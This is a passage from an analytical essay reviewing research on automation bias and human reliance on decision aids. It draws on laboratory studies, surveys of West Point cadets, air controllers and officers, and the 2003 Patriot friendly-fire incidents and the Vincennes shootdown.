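Those figures also show that the students still relied mostly on their own eyes. Someone who ignored the aid would make errors equally often whether it was right or wrong, while someone who always followed it would err every time it was wrong and never when it was right. The students were much closer to ignoring it. The aid influenced them about equally whether it was nearly always right or only slightly better than chance.

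The result reversed when the students answered first and saw the aid's verdict afterwards. At the end, students could earn 50 cents in cafeteria coupons for each correct answer in ten randomly chosen trials, and they had to choose whether to be paid for their own answers or the aid's. Among students who had just learned that the aid had done far better than they had, 81% chose their own answers. In a related experiment, 67% did so even though the aid had made half as many errors as they had. Nearly a quarter of participants in one experiment explained that they trusted the aid less than themselves.

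*The role of trust in automation reliance* (2003) reports three studies that Dzindolet's group ran with students at Cameron University. The students at first assumed that the aid was trustworthy. Once they had seen it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers had explained why the aid might err. The explanation raised both trust and reliance, even when the trust was unwarranted.

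Explaining why an aid makes errors can correct unjustified distrust, but it can also cause unjustified trust. Understanding why errors happen in general makes each one seem less alarming, but it may not help operators recognise a particular error. Knowing that jamming distorts satellite positions helps a gunner only if he can also tell when the receiver is being jammed.

### When overriding an aid helps

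Invented numbers can illustrate what the students gave up. Suppose an aid is right in 90 of 100 cases and an operator working alone is right in 80. An operator who always follows the aid gets 90 right. An operator who follows it in 80 cases and uses their own judgement in the other 20, chosen at random, gets 72 and 16 right, a total of 88.

Overriding helps only if the operator can tell when the aid is wrong. The aid makes ten errors in 100 cases, and a random fifth would contain two of them on average. The score improves as the operator's suspicions fall on more of the errors:

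| Aid's errors among the 20 cases that the operator decides | Right among the 80 left to the aid | Right among the 20 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (chance) | 72 | 16 | 88 |
| 4 | 74 | 16 | 90 |
| 8 | 78 | 16 | 94 |

The operator must be twice as good as chance at spotting the aid's errors to break even. The table also assumes that the operator is still right 80% of the time in the suspicious cases. If fog or camouflage caused the aid's error, it probably makes the case harder for the operator too, which would raise the threshold.

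The example counts all errors equally, but in war some are worse than others. Stopping a sound mission for two minutes may let a target escape, while passing a bad coordinate may kill the people there. An operator could reasonably accept a lower total score to pass fewer bad coordinates. But they would still need some information to tell good coordinates from bad ones, or they would stop missions at random.

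### False alarms and misses

An aid that gives warnings can raise a false alarm or miss a real problem, and people adjust to each error differently. Joachim Meyer, an engineer at Tel Aviv University, introduced a distinction between *compliance*, which means acting when the aid gives a warning, and *reliance*, used here more narrowly than usual to mean carrying on when it gives none. False alarms mainly weaken compliance, and misses mainly weaken reliance.

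Sanchez, in *Factors that affect trust and reliance on an automated aid*, criticised earlier research for looking mostly at an aid's overall error rate and largely ignoring the type and timing of errors. Two aids that are both right 95% of the time can therefore affect their users' behaviour very differently. Research reviewed by Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023) in *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support* found that people generally reduce their use of an aid more after false alarms than after misses. One likely reason is that false alarms are easy to notice, because someone checks and finds nothing wrong, while a miss may never be discovered.

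False alarms are hard to avoid when the problem is rare. Suppose 1% of fire missions have a bad coordinate, and a program flags 90% of the bad ones and 5% of the good ones. In 10,000 missions it would flag 90 bad coordinates and 495 good ones, so about 85% of its warnings would be false. A crew that learned from experience would soon treat the warnings as a nuisance. Yet the chance of a bad coordinate would rise from 1% to about 15% when the program gave a warning, and fall to about 0.1% when it didn't.

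Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, use *signal detection theory* to work out how a person should combine such a warning with their own evidence. The theory sets a threshold for how strong that evidence must be before the person acts:

threshold = (chance of no problem ÷ chance of a problem) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

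The strength of the crew's evidence is how many times more likely that evidence would be if the coordinate were bad than if it were good. If missing a bad coordinate and stopping a good one are equally harmful, the crew should stop and check when this strength exceeds 99 before the program has run, 5.5 after it gives a warning, or about 940 if it has run without a warning. If missing a bad coordinate is 20 times as harmful as stopping a good one, the threshold after a warning falls to about 0.3, so the crew should stop and check even if their own evidence mildly suggests that the coordinate is fine.

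In two laboratory experiments, Douer and Meyer compared people's behaviour with this ideal. Their predictions were mostly close, but people who were poor at the task and had a much better aid relied on it less than they should have. Dzindolet's students had made the same mistake when they chose to be paid for their own answers.

### Cues that people follow without checking

Warden and colleagues found the opposite mistake with a different kind of aid. Their 56 participants wore a headset that added graphics to their view of a real room. They studied a picture of an object for five seconds and then looked for it among 48 similar objects made of toy blocks. In some trials an arrow pointed to the object, and in others a small map showed its position or an icon kept its picture on display. For half of the participants, the cue was wrong in 17% of trials, indicating a lookalike when the object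 itself was missing. The researchers had warned this group that the cues might be wrong and had shown them how to answer "not present".

Without a cue, people were right 65% of the time. A correct arrow raised this to 89% and made them faster, while a wrong arrow lowered it to 13%. The map produced almost the same pattern. With the icon, people were right 80% of the time when the cue was correct and 43% when it was wrong, but they took longer than without a cue.

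Even the unreliable arrow helped on average. If it is right in 83% of trials, accuracy is about 76%, compared with 65% unaided. Based on average accuracy alone, the arrow would be worth recommending, but nearly everyone who received a wrong arrow followed it.

Warden and colleagues attribute this to how compelling the arrow was. Their experiment cannot fully rule out another explanation, that the icon kept a picture of the object in view for people to compare with what they had found, while people with an arrow had to rely on memory. Each participant saw only two wrong cues of each kind, so the exact percentages are uncertain, although the difference between arrow and icon was very large. An earlier study with soldiers found a similar effect for headset arrows.

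A target symbol on a fire direction officer's map display works like the arrow, because it shows the officer where to look without searching. The observer's description, such as "three trucks beside a barn", works like the icon, because the officer can compare it with an image of the place. Hiding the description behind a menu may save time on most missions but make a misplaced symbol much harder to catch.

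Operators are less likely to check an aid when their workload is high. Lee and See describe experiments in which people with several tasks often missed the failures of a highly reliable automated system, while people who only had to monitor it caught almost all of them. Experienced pilots did no better than novices. In one flight simulation, people were substantially better at detecting later failures after they had manual control of the monitoring task for ten minutes.

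### Rare errors and unseen impacts

Most of these experiments let people find out whether the aid had been right, but gun crews often don't find out. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested how much this feedback matters. Participants answered hard questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant. The assistant always argued for the right answer with some participants and always for the wrong answer with others.

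When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, the helpful assistant, which was always right, persuaded them 67% of the time, and the unhelpful one, which was always wrong, persuaded them 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so people followed wrong advice at least as often as right advice. Reliance also started high and fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes. Each question had two options, and students in a trial run averaged only 47%, so participants had little knowledge of their own to check the advice against. A crew firing at a grid reference beyond its view likewise has little to check the software's coordinates against.

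Rare faults would be hard to learn about even with full feedback. Suppose that one mission in 500 has a coordinate error of several hundred metres, and that a crew fires 200 missions. The chance that the crew never meets the fault is (499/500)²⁰⁰, or 67%. If the crew learns where its rounds landed in only one mission in five, the chance that it never finds out about a fault rises to 92%.

A clean record is also weaker evidence than it seems. After 200 missions with known results and no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, at 95% confidence. With 40 known results, the limit is about 7%. Operators are unlikely to reason this way, since each mission that ends without a complaint feels like a success.

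An operator's opinion of an aid can also lag behind changes in its accuracy. Biswas and colleagues found that people revised their estimates of an AI's accuracy in the right direction, but by only about half as much as the evidence justified. Suppose an operator has seen a receiver give eight good positions out of ten, then jamming begins and only five of the next ten are good. Pooling all the results gives 13 out of 20, or 65%. An operator who moves only half as far from the original 80% would estimate 72.5%, while the receiver is now right only 50% of the time.

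Trust in one function also spreads to others. In the same experiment, people who rated the AI ten points higher at the end of one task started the next with an estimate three to four points higher, although its accuracy in the two tasks was unrelated. Lee and Moray's participants, by contrast, trusted each controller separately, and a fault in one pump did not reduce their trust in the other equipment. But they could watch each controller at work, whereas Biswas and colleagues measured what people expected before they had seen any results. An officer who knows that the program's ballistics are sound but has never seen its target locations checked is in the same position as the people in Biswas and colleagues' experiment.

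The faults that operators notice may have little to do with accuracy. A program that freezes or loses messages annoys its users every day, and they lose trust in it even if its coordinates are perfect. A wrong datum setting doesn't disrupt their work, so crews can come to trust a program that runs smoothly but displays wrong coordinates.

### Whether trust ratings predict behaviour

Much of this research relies on asking people how much they trust an aid, and their answers can be a poor guide to what they do. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between how much people said they relied on an AI system and how often they followed its advice, so their answers accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often they followed it. The paper also reports a negative correlation within each of the three groups that saw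 different explanations, which is hard to reconcile with the overall figure unless the groups differed a great deal.

Questions about people's general attitudes are poor predictors of how they use automation. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) notes that earlier studies found no link between people's general tendency to trust and their reliance on AI assistance. In one experiment that Lee and See cite, people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected more of its failures (53%) than people who scored low (19%). Two common scales of trust in automation are also only weakly related to each other.

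Ratings that people give during a task seem more useful. A model that tracked trust and self-confidence over time in Lee and Moray's plant experiment explained 60% to 86% of the variation in how people used the automatic controls. Some of that success came from people's habit of keeping the setting they already had, so predicting that they would simply do the same again would also have been fairly accurate.

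The objection is strongest against Yang and colleagues' results, which are trust ratings. It is weaker against the other studies because they recorded what people did. Dzindolet's students chose how to be paid, Warden's participants picked an object, and Jones's changed or kept their answers. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) argues for measuring reliance separately, as behaviour, and for asking whether people followed the aid when it was right. Someone may report high trust in an aid simply because it agrees with them.

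A survey of an artillery battery could find high trust in its fire-control software without showing whether the crews would catch a bad grid reference. An exercise would measure that directly if it mixed a few wrong coordinates with correct ones and counted how many of the wrong ones the crews stopped.

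## What studies of soldiers, cadets and officers found

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, ran a similar test with pictures of aircraft instead of grid references. They asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Military Academy, to sort the aircraft into friendly and enemy, and then gave them advice that was wrong about half the time. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public who had done the same task for an earlier study.

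### Cadets and civilians on the same task

Participants learned to tell the aircraft apart by the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. They practised on five pictures without a time limit and found out after each one whether they were right. In the ten test rounds they had 10 or 7 seconds per picture, with the key features partly or fully hidden. After answering, they usually read a recommendation from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The text described the adviser as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as still in testing. Participants could then keep their answer or switch.

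The researchers counted over-reliance only in the five easier rounds, where a careful participant could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice. Cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of the rounds with AI advice, including those where the advice was right, and the public did so in 9.0%. In rounds with wrong advice, the rates were 8.3% and 18.2% after adjusting for differences between the groups.

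The real gap between the cadets and the public may be wider, because wrong advice can only mislead someone who started with the right answer, and the cadets were better at the task. They got 77% of the practice pictures right, against 52% for the public. If those scores held in the test rounds, wrong advice misled about 11% of the cadets who started with the right answer, and about 35% of the members of the public who did.

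But with only two possible answers, 52% is hardly better than guessing. People who are guessing have good reason to defer to an adviser that has supposedly passed extensive tests, so some of the public's "automation bias" may have been a sensible response to being bad at the task.

The cause of the difference is also uncertain. Kahn and colleagues think that West Point's education, which covers AI and its military uses, probably helped, but say they cannot prove it. In their statistical model, being a cadet predicted whether someone would follow wrong advice, but practice scores and background in AI did not. The cadets differed from the public in other ways too. They had volunteered from a compulsory course for a tiny bonus mark, 72% were men compared with 43% of the public, and they took the survey in 2025, three years after the public did. The public came from nine countries, including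 China and Russia, so the study does not compare American cadets with American civilians.

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, said in Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now", but he took the result as a sign that such training could work for others.

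The study also reports that cadets were about as prone as the public to algorithm aversion, the rejection of good advice because it comes from a machine (44.4% against 45.1%). These figures are much weaker evidence, because the rounds counted must include some in which the advice agreed with the cadet's first answer. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four rounds out of nine, there should have been about 524 rounds with AI advice in total, close to the 516 the paper counts.

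The advice would have been correct in about 258 of those rounds, and the researchers coded 229 of them as aversion because the cadet did not switch. For all 229 to be refusals of advice, cadets would have had to start with the wrong answer in nearly nine out of ten of these rounds. In most of them, the cadet had probably already chosen the right answer and had no reason to switch. The researchers acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust from confidence in one's own answer, so it cannot show that training leaves cadets' aversion to good advice unchanged.

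Cadets also paid more attention than the public to the adviser's credentials. They switched in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser had passed extensive testing and in 4.6% when it was still in testing, while the public's rates were 11.7% and 11.4%. (A summary table in the paper gives overall switching rates about twice as high, so the difference between the groups is more reliable than the exact rates.) Kahn and colleagues interpret this as calibrated trust. Using the label made sense because participants had no other information about reliability. Yet advisers with either label were right about half the time, so the cadets' trust followed a claim about testing that did not match the adviser's performance. Soldiers who receive a new program certified by headquarters are in much the same position until they see it fail.

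### A little knowledge of AI

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn gave the same task to a public sample of 9,000 adults, about 1,000 in each of the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. They wanted to know how background in AI affects reliance on it. They measured that background with an index that combined factual knowledge, familiarity from news or conversation, and experience of programming or using AI products.

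They expected a curve. People who know nothing about AI should be wary of it, people who know a little should overrate it, and people who know a lot should fall in between. This is a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate their understanding. The chance that a participant switched after AI advice followed that pattern:

| Background in AI | Lowest level | Peak | Highest level |
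|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

Few people were at the upper end of this curve. Three quarters of the answers came from people who scored below about 0.31 on an index from 0 to 1, and only 25 of the 9,000 people answered both knowledge questions correctly. The curve also measures switching, which is a mistake only when the advice is wrong. Because the researchers surveyed each person once, the curve compares different people and cannot show that taking a course would change how often a person switches.

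The cadets fit the curve loosely. They averaged 0.41 on a slightly different version of the index, beyond the point where reliance peaks, and they switched less than the public. A soldier with an afternoon's introduction to an AI tool may be nearer the peak. If the curve holds for soldiers, a short familiarisation course could raise over-reliance before longer training reduces it. Neither study tested soldiers before and after a course.

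Horowitz and Kahn also found the trade-off between trust in the aid and self-confidence that earlier laboratory studies had found in civilians. Participants who got none of the five practice pictures right switched their answers after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who got all five right. How well tested the algorithm was made little difference to people who distrusted AI in general, while people who trusted AI more followed the tested version substantially more often.

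The researchers argued that a public sample was suitable because relatively junior personnel identify aircraft, and they saw no reason to expect those personnel to differ from civilians. The later comparison with West Point cadets undermines that argument, since the cadets were better at the task and harder to mislead.

### Telling users how often an aid fails

The aircraft studies count how often people switched, but they don't establish how often people should have. Wang, Jamieson and Hollands built that standard into their experiments on an aid for infantry. Bryant (2009) summarises the work in *Combat Identification (15au)*, a Canadian defence research report. The aid consists of a laser device on a rifle and a transponder on each friendly soldier's helmet. The laser sends a query, and a working transponder answers. If no answer comes, the person in the sights may be an enemy, a civilian,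 or a friend whose transponder has failed.

The chance that someone who does not answer a transponder query is a friend depends on how often friendly transponders fail and what share of the people in the area are friends. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one friendly transponder in five fails. If 40 of the 100 people in an area are friends, 8 friends and 60 others will not answer, so 12% of the silent people are friends. If 80 of the 100 are friends, 16 friends and 20 others will not answer, so 44% of the silent people are friends. A soldier who learned in the first area that silence usually means "not ours" would often be wrong in the second.

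The researchers recorded how often participants shot enemies and how often they shot friends. They used signal detection theory to calculate from these rates how well each participant told friend from enemy and how readily the participant shot. They then calculated how readily an ideal user of that aid would shoot. The difference between the participant's readiness to shoot and the ideal user's shows over-reliance or under-reliance on the aid.

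Participants struggled to estimate the aid's reliability on their own. Their trust was related to how reliable they believed the aid was, and their reliance was related to their trust, but those beliefs were only weakly related to their reliance. When the researchers told participants the true reliability, their trust and reliance became appropriate.

That is a better result than Dzindolet's group got by explaining why an aid might err, because users can judge how much weight to give the aid from its failure rate but not from an explanation of the causes. But this works only if the rate is accurate for current local conditions. A unit with worn transponder batteries will see more failures than occurred on the test range, and an army may not know the new rate.

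In a second experiment, changing either how users switched on the aid or how it displayed its answer affected participants' trust but generally not their reliance on it. Bryant concludes that a simulated aid can misrepresent how people would trust the real device. A third experiment tested ways of displaying the aid's reliability. A symbol that dimmed and broke up as reliability fell helped participants tell friends from enemies, and they relied on the aid more appropriately when the display combined its verdict and reliability instead of showing them separately.

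Expectations can also shift a soldier's judgement even when no aid is at fault. In another experiment from the Canadian project, 28 army reservists patrolled a simulated village and decided whether each person they met was a friend, a neutral or an enemy. Before some sets of encounters, they read a warning of a general threat. After reading it, they reported more enemies, but they were not significantly better at spotting real ones, and they mistook slightly more friends and neutrals for enemies. A fire direction officer who has just read a warning of an attack may likewise accept a target symbol more readily, whether or not its coordinates are right.

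### Why air controllers preferred pilots in the cockpit

The participants in these experiments had not seen the aid perform in war, but Julia Macdonald and Jacquelyn Schneider questioned people who had directed real air strikes. In 2014 and early 2015, they surveyed and interviewed about 450 US joint terminal attack controllers, who direct air strikes from the ground, and joint fires observers, who help them. Macdonald and Schneider described a range of situations and asked whether they would want a crewed aircraft or a drone overhead.

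Respondents tended to prefer the crewed aircraft. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, describes this preference as dependent on risk, appearing when troops on the ground were under fire. Macdonald and Schneider (2018), in *Trust, Confidence, and the Future of Warfare*, distinguish confidence, the belief that a drone can do the mission, from trust, the willingness to use one. In psychologists' terms, their "confidence" is close to trust and their "trust" is close to reliance. Macdonald and Schneider could not determine how much confidence a controller needs before being willing to rely on a drone.

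Part of the reluctance had a technical basis, which CNAS (2018), a Washington think tank, called an engineering problem. A drone's crew sees sharp video of a small patch of ground, while a pilot in a cockpit can take in the surroundings. This difference matters most when friendly troops are close to the enemy. Some respondents also thought of drone crews as "coffee-drinking gamers" with no emotional tie to the soldiers below.

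Jon Askonas and Colby Howard replied in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, that this picture of drone crews was wrong. They suspected it came from people who had seldom worked with drones, since none of those quoted had described doing so. Macdonald and Schneider then checked their data for an effect of experience. Neither service in Iraq or Afghanistan nor having controlled an armed drone in combat made a significant difference to the preference. Drones accounted for only 20% of the average respondent's missions. Controllers with a higher share leaned slightly more towards drones, but the difference could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.31).

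Contact with the crew had a stronger apparent link to controllers' preferences. Controllers had spoken by phone beforehand with the crew in 30% of missions with crewed aircraft and 13% of missions with drones. Among those who had more contact than average with drone crews, the share that preferred drones or had no preference was twice as high, although this too was not statistically significant (p = 0.11). These results do not settle the dispute, because a real effect of experience could have gone undetected if few controllers had much experience with drones.

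Respondents also recruited other respondents, so the survey may have reached circles of colleagues with similar opinions. Another reply in War on the Rocks objected that drone crews had earned the trust of ground troops over time, and that answers from 2014 and 2015 were a poor guide to 2018. They are an even poorer guide to the drones of 2026. The survey also concerns aircraft flown by remote human crews, so its results reflect trust in distant people as well as in machines.

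### Officers judging strikes and AI tools

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, used a much larger military sample and came closer to actual targeting software, with a detailed replica of a real AI targeting aid. Its two experiments involved 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract, which the security technologist Schneier (2026) reproduced in *AI for Military Support*. The researchers looked for automation bias but found strong evidence of the opposite, an aversion to the aid, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Features that explained the aid's output reduced this aversion.

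According to a Carnegie Endowment article (2026) that seems to describe the same research, participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no automation bias "in this context" and advised caution about relying on a single study.

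A gap in approvals does not show which group judged better. Participants were unfair to the software if it was as reliable as the human officers. But if it was less reliable, or if they had no way to tell, it was reasonable to hesitate over a strike that might kill many civilians. Likewise, explanations that make people approve more strikes help only if those strikes are sound.

Lushenko studied more senior people, officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, most of them aged 36 to 55. In October 2023 he asked them to rate their trust in AI systems in a war against an equally matched opponent. He used a *conjoint* experiment, in which each officer rates several invented systems whose features vary at random, which lets the researcher estimate how much each feature matters. The nine features included the system's purpose, precision and independence from human control, as well as the civilian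 casualties and who regulated the system.

Officers' average trust, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose with the system's precision, from 0.59 for moderate precision to 0.62 for substantial and 0.70 for maximum precision. Officers also trusted AI more for collecting intelligence (0.68) than for strikes, and more when humans kept some control and international rules applied. In an earlier essay, *Trust but verify*, Lushenko (2024) reported that service members generally doubted the merits of teaming with AI in such a war.

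Lushenko argues that these results contradict the claim that military personnel defer uncritically to machines. The results show that officers distinguish between systems when told how the systems differ. But no officer in the study used a system or received a wrong recommendation, so the ratings don't show how officers would respond to one.

### Military training and deference

None of the military samples showed heavy deference to machines. Cadets rarely changed their answers to match wrong advice, Israeli personnel held back from strikes that software recommended, and controllers wanted a pilot overhead.

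The samples differ on whether it matters that the adviser is a machine. West Point cadets treated the algorithm and the human analyst almost alike, switching in 6.5% of rounds with the algorithm and 6.1% with the analyst. The Israeli participants and the American controllers preferred people, probably because their tasks involved higher stakes. The cadets identified aircraft in a survey, which harmed nobody even in the scenario, whereas the Israeli experiments asked people to approve strikes and the American survey asked them to imagine troops under fire. In both the Israeli and American controller samples, the preference for people was stronger when more lives were at stake. This fits earlier research on algorithm aversion, which found that people become more cautious about algorithms as the stakes rise.

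It is harder to say whether military training causes any of this. Only the West Point study compared military people with civilians, and its results could reflect either training or the kind of person who enters the academy. Among the American controllers, combat service made no detectable difference. The evidence gives some reason to doubt that military discipline makes people obey software, but much less reason to think that training protects them from its mistakes.

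### What a screen task leaves out

Bad advice was easier to resist in the aircraft task than it is in a fire mission. Participants looked at the picture and committed to an answer before they saw the recommendation. That order probably helped, since Dzindolet's students also favoured their own judgement when they answered first. In a fire direction centre, the coordinates usually arrive first, so the officer has no earlier answer to defend.

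The harder rounds, in which a feature was completely hidden, were the most like a fire mission, because the officer often has no picture either. Nobody could verify the advice by looking in these rounds, so Kahn and colleagues left them out of their count of over-reliance. In Horowitz and Kahn's larger sample, people were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to switch after AI advice in the harder rounds.

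Ten pictures are also too few to make participants complacent. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varies. The adviser in their task was wrong about half the time, so the results are weak evidence of how soldiers treat software that rarely fails.

Each participant decided alone, with a known question on the screen. The West Point study could not measure what people miss when the software gives no warning, because participants always received a recommendation before they could change anything. In a real headquarters, software may also choose which targets an officer sees. A 2026 essay in War on the Rocks distinguishes this from giving too much weight to one visible option, because the other options never appear. An officer who scored perfectly in the aircraft task could still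 approve the best target on a list that leaves out a better one.

The aircraft task put participants under real time pressure, but nobody died because of a slow or wrong answer. People who imagine deadly consequences tend to become more cautious about software, but under fire the same fear could make them accept the first coordinates they receive.

Experiments under more realistic conditions are difficult to control. The Australian Army Research Centre describes a pilot study of AI-supported battlefield decisions that ended with a call for more rigorous experiments, because other influences could have affected the results. The team then opted for a choice experiment, in which participants pick between options whose features the researchers vary, and followed it with open questions about their reasons. This design makes it easier to tell what influenced a decision, but participants are still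 not in danger when they choose.

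## Patriot and Aegis: when crews acted on a wrong picture

Air-defence crews, unlike people doing a screen task, may be looking at the symbol of a weapon that is about to kill them. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Army crews shot down two friendly aircraft with Patriot, the missile system that had failed to fire at Dhahran in 1991. In 1988 the USS Vincennes, a cruiser with the US Navy's Aegis air-defence system, shot down an Iranian airliner. The inquiries only partly support automation bias as the explanation, although in all three cases a crew with advanced software fired on an aircraft it should have left alone.

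All three cases involve *identification friend or foe* (IFF). A ground station or ship sends a radio query, and a transponder on the aircraft answers with a code. As with the rifle-mounted aid in the Canadian experiments, a target that doesn't answer may be an enemy or a friend with a broken transponder.

### The Tornado, March 2003

Shortly before midnight GMT on 22 March 2003, two Royal Air Force Tornado jets were returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem, an air base in Kuwait. The second had just begun its descent, at about 18,000 feet, when a Patriot missile hit it and killed the pilot and navigator.

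The Patriot crew had been watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the RAF Board of Inquiry, the symbol on their radar screen indicated an anti-radiation missile coming directly towards them. Such a missile homes in on a radar's transmissions, so the crew had reason to think they were its target. They sent an IFF query and received no answer. With about one minute to decide, they fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

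The computer recognised anti-radiation missiles partly by how they fly. Its criteria were very broad because they covered the many types in use around the world, and a Tornado starting its descent met them. The Board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

Three other sources could have corrected the classification:

- The Tornado's encrypted IFF, called Mode 4, did not answer. The Board's most likely explanation was a power supply failure, which the cockpit instruments might not have shown. Ground crew had tested the equipment before the flight, but the Board found no firm evidence that it had answered a single query during the mission.
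- All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, Mode 1. The battery had not loaded the Mode 1 codes.
- Battalion headquarters had a wider view of the airspace. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio, through a neighbouring battery.

McCarthy's MIT thesis on the case, *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (2013), concluded that the battery depended on a single source of identification, which failed. The IFF query was also a weaker check than it seemed, because the software already used a missing IFF reply as one of its criteria for classifying an object as hostile. A crew that queried the aircraft and got no reply therefore learned little beyond what the symbol already reflected.

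The Board found that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the crew could not know that, and if the symbol had been correct, they could have died waiting. Their instructors had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had given them little practice in recognising false alarms. A separate US investigation, reported by the Pentagon in *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), found that the crew had followed existing procedures and had not been negligent.

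The RAF's own procedures also contributed. The planners who wrote the return procedures had not allowed for where the Patriot batteries stood or where their missiles could reach. Aircrew could use the procedure for flying home with a failed IFF only if they knew it had failed.

### The F/A-18, April 2003

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second look before any Patriot fired. They kept the batteries in automatic mode, in which the system fires unless an operator stops it, but put the launchers on standby so that no missile could launch until someone returned a launcher to ready. The precaution failed eleven days later (Hawley, 2017, *Patriot Wars*). John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s and led the laboratory's study of the 2003 incidents.

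On 2 April, near Karbala in central Iraq, the system displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist. Investigators later traced the false track to electromagnetic interference between radars. The tactical director, the officer controlling several batteries from battalion level, wanted to prepare to fire and ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor, a new type that uses its own seeker to find its target in the last part of its flight, homed in on a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

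US Central Command's summary of its investigation, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), differs from Hawley's account on important points. According to the summary, a Patriot battery mistook the aircraft for a missile and told the command centre, which labelled its path a missile track. Seconds later, a second battery closer to the front made the same mistake and decided that the missile was heading for it and the unit it was defending. The matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident", and the command centre ordered two launches. The summary did not explain how operators had confused a plane with a much faster missile. Hawley's account explains this, since the track was never the plane's, but it describes a misunderstanding where the summary describes a deliberate order.

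In both versions, the operators treated the second battery's report as confirmation. But it came from the same kind of radar running the same kind of software, and the command centre had already labelled the track, so both reports could have had the same cause. More reports of this kind could not have corrected the error. An airborne radar plane or a list of friendly flights would have been an independent check.

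Neither account gives the time the operators had to decide. They also differ on blame. According to Hawley, an Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had not aborted the interceptor in flight, a judgment Hawley considered hindsight. A Central Command spokeswoman told the Post that no disciplinary action was warranted.

### How Patriot crews learned to trust the system

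Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where almost anything on the radar would be hostile. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft. Hawley's early studies supported the view that automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft, and the Army's first instructions told crews not to use it. In 1991 crews used it against Iraqi Scuds, which arrive too fast for a person to manage each step, and the Army was very pleased with the results. In Hawley's account, the Army then used less experienced crews and shortened their training.

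Hawley warned the Army in a 1992 paper that this would end badly. After the 2003 incidents, a specialist on the Army's investigating team told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened. He mainly faults the Army for telling crews to trust the system without question and for certifying them through "rote drills" that didn't teach them to question a track. He is hardly a neutral witness, since the accidents proved him right. But the Defense Science Board (2005) also found that operators had learned to trust the software in a largely automatic system, and the RAF Board said much the same of the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado.

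The Defense Science Board thought this way of operating suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor fit for Iraq. In 30 days of fighting, Patriots engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Those figures allow a rough estimate of how much the crews should have trusted a threat symbol.

Hawley counts 11 Patriot engagements in the war, nine against ballistic missiles and two that hit friendly aircraft, so 18% were mistaken. As with warnings about rare bad coordinates, this is the rate that matters to a crew looking at a threat symbol, even though the system and its crews treated friendly aircraft correctly in more than 99.99% of 41,000 sorties. The only target that crews engaged as an anti-radiation missile was the Tornado, one of the two friendly aircraft.

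Some operators did have doubts. A press account reprinted in the AI Incident Database describes a battery whose screens showed spurious ballistic missiles. The crew knew that some tracks were false but could not tell which.

### The airliner that was climbing

On 3 July 1988 the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that the Iranian air force also used. Seven minutes later the ship fired two missiles at the airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The crew believed an Iranian F-14 fighter was diving towards them, but Aegis had recorded an aircraft climbing steadily and sending a civilian IFF code.

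The crew first got the aircraft's identity wrong. An operator had set the IFF equipment to listen for replies from the area around Bandar Abbas. The listening window did not follow an aircraft selected on the screen, so he had to move it by hand as the aircraft flew on. He picked up a military code, probably from another plane at the airport, and attributed it to the airliner. According to *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), an account by the US Navy's chief historian, a sailor then checked the airline timetable and did not find the flight. The flight was 27 minutes late, Iran and Dubai were in different time zones, and the control room was dark.

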